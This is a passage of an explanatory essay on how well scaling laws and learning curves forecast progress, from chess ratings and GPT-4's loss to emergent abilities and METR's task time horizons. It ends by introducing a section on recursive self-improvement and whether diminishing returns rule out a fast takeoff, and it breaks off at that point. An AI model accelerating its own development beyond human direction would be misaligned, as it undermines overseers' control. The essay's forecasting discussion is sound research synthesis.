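| 14–17 | 414 | 457 | 45 | 104 | 115 |
| 18–20 | 107 | 270 | 39 | 88 | 75 |

Across all the players, the exponential missed later ratings by about 137 rating points on average, and the power law by about 200. Someone rated 137 points above an opponent can expect to score 69 percent against them, so even the exponential's errors often amounted to a clear difference in strength. Its errors were more than twice as large for the later years as for the years it was fitted to. Among players who started at ages 18 to 20, the power law fitted the early years worse than the exponential did but predicted the later years better.

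It is also hard to predict from five years of ratings where a player will end up. To illustrate the two formulas, Gaschler and colleagues give one imaginary player a rating of 1,830 − 790e^(−0.18t) in year t and another a rating of 2,200 − 1,000t^(−0.3). The ratings are never more than about 110 points apart in the first 20 years, and both are about 1,700 in year 10. But the first approaches a limit of 1,830 and the second a limit of 2,200. The second player would need more than 2,000 years to get within 100 points of that limit.

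Both formulas also require the biggest yearly gain to come first. But among players who started young, yearly gains grew for the first few years. These children were playing more tournament games each year, but their gain per game rose too, so the extra games don't fully explain the pattern. Practice at home or in a club might explain the rest, but the federation has no record of it. When the researchers divided all the players into thirds by how much they gained in their first three years, only the top third followed the shape the formulas predict. The bottom third lost a few points at first and later partly caught up.

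While a player's gains are still growing, the best fit of either formula is nearly a straight line, which doesn't show where the improvement will end. Evans and colleagues' delayed exponential can describe a slow start, but its asymptote is just as hard to estimate until the gains begin to shrink. Early results were more useful for comparing players. Those who gained most in the first three years were still ahead, on average, in year ten.

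### From small models to GPT-4

OpenAI made the best-known forecast from a scaling law shortly after it began training GPT-4. It predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law with an asymptote to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very accurate.

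OpenAI had designed its training methods to behave the same way at every size, whereas a child's teachers, opponents and free time all change over ten years of chess. Loss on a large body of text is also less noisy than a rating based on a few dozen games a year, because it is an average over many predictions. Still, this was one forecast by one company, which published a graph of the result but did not state the size of the error.

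A forecast made in advance is better evidence than most earlier claims about scaling laws had. In 2021 Viering and Loog found that the first studies to report power laws in deep learning offered only graphs as evidence. Hestness and colleagues covered a much wider range of data, but did not try another formula or measure how well the power law fitted. Viering and Loog concluded that a power law was only "a good candidate".

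When researchers did compare formulas, the best one depended partly on how they were scored, and, as with the chess players, a better fit did not guarantee better predictions. One study in the review trained decision trees, a simple kind of model, on 121 data sets and scored the formulas only on the points used to fit them. In 86 cases one of the formulas fitted the learning curve well, and the best was an exponential in 64 of them and a power law in 13. In another study, which scored predictions for larger training sets, a power law with an asymptote did best overall.

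### When the exponent changes

A power law has one exponent, but some curves become steeper or shallower as the scale increases. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula in which the exponent can change. With one change, or "break", it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error, x is the amount of data, parameters or compute, and a is the asymptote. The break is at x = d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. The exponent is c₀ when x is well below d and c₀ + c₁ when x is well above it.

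Suppose a is 0, b is 1, and the exponent changes sharply from 0.1 to 0.3 at x = 1,000. The error is 0.63 at x = 100 and 0.50 at x = 1,000. A forecaster who has only these results would predict an error of 0.25 at x = 1,000,000, but the actual error would be 0.06.

With enough breaks, this formula can match almost any smooth curve, so a close fit is no evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues therefore tested its predictions at scales larger than those used to fit it. Of the five formulas compared, it predicted best on 69 percent of image-recognition tasks and 75 percent of language tasks, while the runners-up were best on 14 and 10 percent. In one case they report accurate predictions at more than 100,000 times the largest scale in the fit. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the same kind of test, and every graph of its results includes points left out of the fit.

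The formula can't locate a break that lies beyond the data. When Caballero and colleagues trained transformers to add four-digit numbers, performance improved suddenly once the training set was large enough. They could predict the rest of the curve only if they included results from training sets of at least 720 examples, near the break. More careful measurement at smaller sizes would not have solved the problem, because each point was already an average of more than 1,000 training runs. A person's change of strategy is equally hard to predict from earlier scores.

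### The Skaling law

*Skaling*, published by researchers at Meta in August 2026, raises the sum of the size and data terms in Hoffmann's loss formula to a power, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

If k is 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. If k is below 1, extra text lowers the loss more for a large model than for a small one. The researchers fitted this formula, Hoffmann's and a nine-constant formula called Farseer to two collections of training runs. They held back the runs with the largest models, those with the most text, and a few that went beyond the rest in both. The table gives the average error in the predicted loss.

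| Runs held back | Hoffmann | Farseer | Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer collection, larger models | 1.48% | 2.37% | 0.47% |
| Farseer collection, more text | 1.98% | 4.13% | 0.88% |
| Farseer collection, beyond both | 2.46% | 2.43% | 2.31% |
| Meta's collection, larger models | 0.83% | 0.90% | 0.39% |
| Meta's collection, more text | 1.44% | 4.45% | 0.58% |
| Meta's collection, beyond both | 5.17% | 3.98% | 0.70% |

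Even a 5 percent error is large for a language model's loss. At a loss of 2.00, it is an error of 0.10, and Chinchilla's entire reducible loss is only about 0.16 according to the re-fitted formula. The quality of the fit also gave no sign of trouble, since Hoffmann's formula missed by only 0.8 percent within the range of Meta's data and explained over 99 percent of the variation there.

The Skaling law did only about as well as the other formula on Hoffmann's original measurements and on a set of models trained on code, where the best value of k was closer to 1. The tests that extrapolate furthest are also small, with seven runs in one collection and three in the other.

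The two formulas differ most in their estimates of the asymptote, which is the irreducible loss. Hoffmann's formula gives 1.75 on Meta's data and 0.45 on the Farseer data, while the Skaling law gives 1.14 and 0.03. The researchers don't believe the irreducible loss is really close to zero. A smaller k makes the reducible part of the loss fall more slowly at large scales, so a low asymptote with a small k produces nearly the same curve as a high asymptote with k at 1. None of their runs was large enough to distinguish the two. A formula can therefore predict the loss very well over the next tenfold increase in compute without being any guide to the lowest possible loss.

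Small errors in the data also matter more as the forecast extends further. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) works this out for a power law whose asymptote is known. Suppose a developer trains models at five sizes, each ten times the one before. If the reducible loss of the largest model, usually the most expensive to retrain, is 1 percent too high by chance, the forecast for the next size up will be about 0.8 percent too high, and the forecast five sizes up about 1.6 percent too high. The same error in the middle model shifts either forecast by only 0.2 percent.

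### From loss to test scores

A good forecast of a model's loss isn't enough to predict whether the model will write working programs or answer medical questions correctly, which is what most people want to know. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a test may depend on only a small part of that text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in how well they perform tasks.

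Multiple-choice tests add a further difficulty. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces it to the probability that models assign to wrong options. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 40 percent to the right answer and 30 percent to the most likely wrong one, while a larger model assigns them 45 and 50 percent. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a developer also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

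OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. On another test, hindsight neglect, scores had fallen as models got larger. Extending that curve would have predicted a further fall, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

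### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By this definition, nobody could predict an emergent ability simply by extending the scores of smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task's answer is ten tokens long, and every tenfold increase in compute halves the model's loss per token. The answer passes only if all ten tokens are right. For simplicity, assume the chance of getting one token right doesn't depend on the others.

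| Compute | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The loss per token improves by the same factor at every step, but the last column alone would suggest that the two smallest models can hardly do the task and that the ability appears around the third. Schaeffer tested this explanation by applying similarly harsh scoring to a vision model, according to Stanford HAI. The vision model also showed an apparent emergent ability, although nobody had claimed that vision models have them.

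If this fully explains the jump, a forecaster can remove it by taking logarithms. The natural logarithms of the last column, without their minus signs, are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, which again follow a power law. OpenAI used the average logarithm of the pass rate for its programming forecast. But the method works only if the small models sometimes succeed. The smallest model in the table would need about 3,000 attempts for each success, and OpenAI restricted its formula to problems that every model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts.

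One response is that pass-or-fail scoring often reflects what people need, since a program with one wrong character may not run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that a score should be judged by how it relates to mastery of the task, as well as by whether it can change gradually. It also describes a reply by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once a model's pre-training loss falls below a certain level, even when the scoring gives partial credit. If they are right, a developer can predict when a model will reach a given loss, but may not know how low the loss must be for an ability to appear until some model has reached that level.

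Another reply is that results depend partly on luck. Developers start training from random parameter values, and two runs that differ only in these values can end differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that on some tasks, models of the same size split into a group that does well and a group that does badly. The chance of landing in the better group rises gradually with size. They found the same pattern when they measured loss, so harsh scoring can't be the only cause.

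For example, suppose that a successful run scores 90 and a failed one 25, and that the chance of success is 10 percent for small models, 50 percent for medium ones and 90 percent for large ones. The average score rises steadily with size, from 31.5 to 57.5 to 83.5. But a developer who does only one run at each size might well see 25, 25 and 90. Averaging people's practice curves hides individual jumps in much the same way.

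*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found sudden jumps within single training runs as well. Its experiments used ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Scores jumped when a model learned a particular attention pattern (which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one). These models are very small, and the largest developers rarely train the same model ten times, so it is hard to know how much luck affects frontier models.

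Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is convincing for tasks with long answers and strict scoring, and better measurement makes scores easier to predict there. It doesn't cover jumps that remain when researchers measure loss. For those jumps, a forecaster can at most give the probability that a model of a certain size will have the ability.

### How often do scores follow a predictable curve?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, or followed no clear trend. They counted a task as predictable only if its score formed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. This criterion excludes even a smooth S-curve, so another formula might describe more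 than 39 percent of the tasks, although an S-curve is hard to extend from its flat early part.

The results also depended on details that a forecaster might overlook. Two research teams trained models on some of the same text and tested them on the same question-answering task, but one team offered fewer answer choices. Its scores moved up and down with scale, while the other team's followed a clean curve. In another comparison, switching the text used to measure loss from web pages to program code reversed which of two training sets seemed better.

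Five months later, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In 130 experiments at Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks. They predicted the scores directly from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is compute. This is the same relation as in the ten-token example. For models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any in the fit, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. A broken scaling law with one break, which has more constants, was off by 2.5 points on average.

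When Krajewski and colleagues first predicted the loss on the correct answers from compute and then predicted the score from that loss, their average error was about three times as large as with the direct formula. They attribute this to errors in the first step growing in the second.

They got these good results under favourable conditions, keeping the training method and the mixture of text the same at every size and excluding from the fit any score less than 5 points above chance. When they trained on web pages alone, the models did no better than chance at code and mathematics, so there was no curve to extend. Lourie and colleagues included many tasks of that kind, which may account for much of the disagreement. A model's score is often predictable over a short range once it can do part of the task, provided the developer changes only scale. Before that point, early results are little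 help in predicting later ones.

The models people use have been trained further after pre-training, in ways that vary between developers. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied thousands of such models. For each of six tests, they drew an S-shaped curve so that 98 percent of the models with a given amount of pre-training compute scored below it. They then checked the curve against models from the next period, usually three months. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of 98 percent. That measure is lenient, because a curve drawn far above every model would also be off by only 2 points, but a second measure that penalises such curves was stable too.

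The main exception was mathematics, where new models beat the old curve more often than expected. After pre-training, models score well below what they can reach in mathematics, so better methods of further training have more room to help. But on a broad test of knowledge, models are already near the curve after pre-training. Compute may therefore be a better guide to a model's knowledge than to its reasoning.

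### How far beyond the data?

| Forecast | Distance beyond the fitted data | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Chess ratings, by an exponential | Five years of data, at least five more predicted | 88 to 198 points, depending on starting age |
| GPT-4's loss | 10,000 times the compute | Small, but no figure published |
| Loss in Meta's most distant runs | About 10 times the compute | 0.7% with the Skaling law, 5.2% with Hoffmann's formula |
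| Scores on 12 benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2 percentage points on average |

The evidence supports a rough forecast of one person's performance over about as many years as the data cover, and only if the yearly gains have begun to shrink. A model's loss is far more predictable, but the evidence is strongest for about a tenfold increase in compute. Forecasts for models with thousands of times the compute have succeeded, though developers have little reason to publish the ones that fail. Many tests cover much smaller increases. For example, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) checks its new scaling law on three runs with only twice the compute of the largest runs in the fit. Test scores have proved predictable over about the same range as loss, or a slightly shorter one, and for fewer tasks.

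Asymptotes are the least reliable part of these forecasts, for both people and models, because formulas that give similar predictions for the next few years or the next tenfold increase can give completely different limits. A well-tested curve is therefore useful for predicting whether progress will continue for one more step, but not very useful for predicting where it will stop. In the successful forecasts from small models to large ones, the training method also stayed fixed. Developers will change their methods during the several years covered by forecasts that extend a trend in time horizons.

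## How do diminishing returns add up to steady growth over time?

If compute grows exponentially, even a power law with a small exponent produces steady improvement from year to year.

### Growing inputs

Suppose that a model's reducible error is a × C^(−b), where C is training compute, and that compute grows as C₀ × e^(gt), where t is the time in years and g is the growth rate. Substituting the second formula into the first gives

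error = a × C₀^(−b) × e^(−bgt)

The reducible error falls by the same percentage every year. Each improvement takes more compute than the one before, but developers also use more compute each year, and the two effects cancel. For example, if b is 0.15 and compute grows fourfold a year, g is 1.39 and bg is 0.21. The reducible error then falls by about 19 percent a year and halves about every 40 months.

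People who study technology found the same result decades ago. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed fraction each time total output doubles. Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, but in its general form, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws predict the same costs if output grows exponentially. If each doubling of total output cuts costs by 20 percent, and output grows by 40 percent a year, total output doubles about every two years and costs fall by about 10 percent a year.

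Béla Nagy and colleagues tested both laws in 2013 on records of 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the early part of a record and compared its predictions with what happened later. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind, because the output of these technologies had tended to grow exponentially.

The near tie makes it hard to tell from past data whether production or the passage of time lowered costs. The difference matters once production stops growing. When the factory in the example above reaches that point, it has made about three years' worth of goods at its current rate. Its total output then takes three years to double, six to double again and twelve to double a third time, so under Wright's law its costs fall more and more slowly. Under Moore's law, costs would keep falling by 10 percent a year.

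Novikov describes neural scaling laws as Wright's curve with tokens in place of aircraft. This comparison omits that a factory's experience accumulates, while developers mostly train each new model from scratch. The scaling law therefore includes only the compute used to train that model. A developer who uses the same amount of compute every year gets the same loss each time, unless the methods improve.

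Someone who practises the same number of hours each day is like the factory with level output. Each doubling of their total practice takes as long as all the practice before it. The table compares such a person, with a generous exponent of 0.5, to a series of models with an exponent of 0.15 and fourfold growth in compute. Both have an error of 1 in the first year.

| Year | Person's total practice | Person's error | Model's compute | Model's error |
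|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 4 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 64 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.35 | 16,000 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.25 | 1 billion | 0.04 |

The person is ahead for the first four years, then falls behind permanently. To increase practice as fast as compute grows, someone who practises one hour a day this year would need to practise 4 hours a day next year, 16 the year after and 64 the year after that. Developers can't sustain that growth in compute indefinitely either, and when it slows, the improvement from added compute must slow too.

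Heathcote and colleagues found that an exponential fits most individuals' practice curves better than a power law does. With steady practice, a person's error above the asymptote also falls by a constant percentage per year, so a graph of their progress can look the same as a graph of AI progress. But the person can keep up this rate without practising more each year, while AI developers need ever larger budgets.

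### From fewer errors to longer tasks

A slow, steady fall in error can produce fast growth in the length of task that a model can complete. Suppose that a task has n steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that every step has the same independent chance, ε, of a mistake. The chance of success is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to one half and solving for n gives

n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

| Error per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
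|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 | Less than 1 |
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.5 percent doubles the length of task it completes half the time, though the gain would look trivial on a test of single steps. A further quarter of a percentage point doubles the length again.

In September 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this idea by giving models both the plan and all the facts they needed, so that only the execution could go wrong. The models had to look up the numbers assigned to certain words and keep a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more steps, even when the smaller ones were already almost perfect on a single step. But the error rate per step also rose as the task went on, partly because a model made more mistakes when its context already contained some of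 its own. Making the models larger did not fix this problem, but training them to reason before answering largely did.

In May 2025, Toby Ord proposed a simpler rule, that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. If it succeeded at 50 percent of tasks of a given length, it would succeed at 25 percent of tasks twice as long and about 6 percent of tasks four times as long. Ord found that this rule fit METR's measurements fairly well.

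### Are the steps independent?

Ord's rule predicts that, if the failure rate is constant, the tasks a model completes half the time should be about 3.1 times as long as those it completes 80 percent of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, puts the ratio at roughly 5. Success rates therefore fall more gradually as tasks get longer than they would if the failure rate were constant.

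A likely reason is that tasks of equal length are not equally hard. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt were a separate coin toss, the agent would succeed every time on only about 1.6 percent of the tasks and fail every time on another 1.6 percent. So failure often means that the model can't do something the task requires, not that it slipped on one of many steps. A model's horizon can then lengthen because it gains a missing skill, even if it slips just as often.

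Agents can also correct their mistakes. If an agent errs on 1 percent of steps but finds and repairs 90 percent of its errors, only 0.1 percent of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. Repairing 95 percent would double that length to about 1,386 steps, even though the agent would make mistakes just as often.

Some forecasters expect error correction to make task length grow faster than exponentially. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports the argument that once AI learns the general planning and error-correction skills that multiweek tasks require, it should be able to do multimonth tasks too. In the formula, mistakes would stop accumulating with length. The argument seems sound for tasks where mistakes soon become visible, but it is weaker for a research project whose first wrong decision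 comes to light only after a year.

### METR's trend

METR's time horizons come from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times skilled people on each task and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then has a model try the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

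The steps within a long task also have to depend on one another. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could divide up the work. A typical long task is debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem.

The trend has become steeper. In the next table, the second and third rows come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), and the last row comes from Kinniment and colleagues.

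| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 6.1 months | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 4.4 months | 6.5-fold |
| As of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. On average, the horizon doubled about every 4.2 months, which fits the table.

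The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. Multiplying every horizon by the same number does not change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it, which could happen if METR hired better people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler had no data to test for that.

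Equal multiples of the time a task takes people may not be equal steps in difficulty for a model, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard 228 tasks were for 26 models and finds that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This easy stretch probably made the earlier trend look better than it was, but it can't explain the current pace, because leading models had passed that range by March 2025.

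Individual estimates for long tasks are very noisy. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) judged that prediction much too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks and few of them were long. The horizon had reached 27 hours by November, so the first prediction looks closer than Cotra thought in March, although METR has changed the tasks since.

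Epoch AI also tested whether progress has sped up. It fitted different curves to part of the data and compared how well they predicted the rest. Three of the four measures it examined, including METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models.

### Forty months or 3.6?

In the first example, reducible error halved every 40 months. If the error per step fell in proportion to it, the time horizon would double every 40 months too, about eleven times more slowly than METR reports. For the horizon to grow tenfold a year, the error per step would have to fall by 90 percent a year instead of 19 percent. With an exponent of 0.15, that would require compute to grow by a factor of about five million a year.

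Algorithmic progress closes part of the gap. Genewein and colleagues, cited earlier, estimate it at threefold a year, on top of growth in compute close to the fourfold assumed here. The NanoGPT speedrun gives a similar figure. METR notes that, by some measures, training a model like GPT-2 has become 700 times more efficient since GPT-2 came out in 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. Contributors to the speedrun have also kept up a steady percentage gain per improvement, apparently without working longer on each one, which surprised METR. If effective compute grows tenfold a year in total, the doubling time in the example falls from 40 months to 24.

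That is still nearly seven times too long. The most likely cause is the assumption that step error follows pre-training loss, and recently published figures are strong evidence against it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the loss of 13 of the company's models on a sample of its own code that was not in their training data. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had much the same loss. In that time, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows more than twentyfold.

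Most of that growth must have come after pre-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their pre-training losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, still regards loss as a good way to forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Pachocki thinks the later methods mostly harness intelligence that pre-training creates. Both views could be right if reinforcement learning helps a model use what it already knows to do longer tasks, without making it better at predicting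 text.

Some of this growth may have been temporary, since developers could multiply reinforcement learning compute cheaply only while it was a small share of the total. The first large increases brought no sudden leap. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt judged that progress that year had been perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, although it had earlier seemed possible that the horizon would reach 8 hours by then.

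Since February 2026 pre-training has improved much faster too. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times the earlier rate. At that pace, it falls as far in six months as it had in the previous three years. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pre-training for two years, while its researchers' other improvements went unused. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If reducible loss had been falling by 19 percent a year before 2026, a yearly drop of 0.022 would mean that only about 0.11 was left, and the new pace would eliminate that within nine months. More likely, a good deal was left and OpenAI had been falling short of its own scaling curve. If so, the decline should slow once it has caught up. Ord says the graph's shape could be an artefact of measurement,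 and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

The jump in pre-training did not show up in broader measures of capability. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a research note of 5 December in which METR suggests, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, and that this could hide a change in loss. Whatever the reason, loss hardly moved while horizons grew quickly, and then fell quickly without a matching jump in capability, so a forecaster can't use a fixed formula to convert loss into capability.

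Run-time computation could fill a large part of the gap, depending on how a model uses it. The crudest method is to repeat the whole task until a checker accepts the result. With a constant failure rate, an agent needs two or three attempts for a 50% chance of completing a task twice as long as its horizon, 11 for a task four times as long, and 177 for one eight times as long. This method therefore soon requires too much computation.

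Checking each step works much better. If a model noticed every mistake immediately and retried the step once, a step would fail only when both tries went wrong. An error rate of 1 percent would fall to 0.01 percent, and the horizon would rise from 69 steps to about 6,900, for about 1 percent more work. No real agent notices every mistake, but a small improvement in checking could lengthen the tasks an agent can complete far more than a big improvement in loss.

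Outsiders have trouble telling which of these is happening because developers usually plot scores against the logarithm of run-time compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that brute force can look much like better reasoning on such a graph. OpenAI's charts for o1 gave little evidence either way.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI may also have contributed by speeding up its own development. But no one can use the data to divide the missing growth reliably among these causes, and some of them, such as reinforcement learning and run-time computation, overlap.

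### Horizons at work

The trend could also be a poor guide to ordinary work. The writer Ramez Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), using figures on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. By his account, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks at 80 percent success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast of a fast takeoff, the ratios are 111 and 114. Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons must therefore be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

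Part of this gap comes from extrapolation, because Naam's 26.7 hours is reconstructed from Epoch AI's capability index. METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours at 50 percent success for the best public models. If the 80 percent horizon is still about five times shorter, it is between 5 and 6 hours, which makes OpenAI's 12 minutes about 27 times too short instead of 133 times.

OpenAI's figures come from *Research acceleration* (2026), its report on how its researchers use agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates for tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The last two rows of the table below are rough estimates, calculated by drawing an S-shaped curve like METR's through each month's two success rates.

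| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80 percent horizon is close to Naam's, and it grew by only about 30 percent in seven months. This supports Naam's claim that reliable performance at work is improving much more slowly than the forecasts assume. But the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The gain on longer tasks is also clear from the success rates alone, without fitting a curve. The 80 percent figures are less certain because they describe tasks much shorter than any in the two groups. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated during the year, and that may explain some of the change in either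 direction.

Critics have replied to Naam that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies, and that some requests may be impossible. The last point matters more than it might seem. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate and a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours on tasks it can do, but it can't do some share of the requests, however short they are, perhaps because it lacks a password or crucial information.

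| Share of impossible requests | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 15% | 7.7 hours | 52 minutes |
| 19% | 7.0 hours | 11 minutes |

A capable agent can therefore have a very short horizon at 80 percent success, and a slight change in the mix of requests can outweigh several months of progress. Naam could fairly answer that employees do make such requests, and that an employer cares whether the work gets done. But a short horizon doesn't mean the agent goes off track after 11 minutes.

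OpenAI's results vary widely with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. This variation also explains how OpenAI could announce in September, in an earlier report of the same name, that its agents can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, even though they may still fail at many that take an hour.

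METR had warned about much of this. Its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and it found that agents do worse on messier ones. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Reinforcement learning probably widens the difference, because it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. Naam's objection is therefore strongest against forecasters who treat METR's horizon as the length of any job that AI can do.

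A forecast depends most on whether the gap between benchmark and workplace is growing. At 50 percent success, METR's benchmark horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's workplace horizon of 2.2 hours. If both doubled every 3.6 months, the workplace would stay about 13 months behind the benchmark. If OpenAI's horizon instead continues to double every five months, the ratio between the two will nearly double each year. Seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, isn't enough to tell which is right.

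## Do diminishing returns rule out a fast takeoff?

The trends in the last section depend on companies spending more every year. If AI did the research that improves AI, research effort would grow as the AI improved, even on the same chips. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that returns diminish, but people disagree about whether they diminish faster than research effort grows.

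### The case against an explosion

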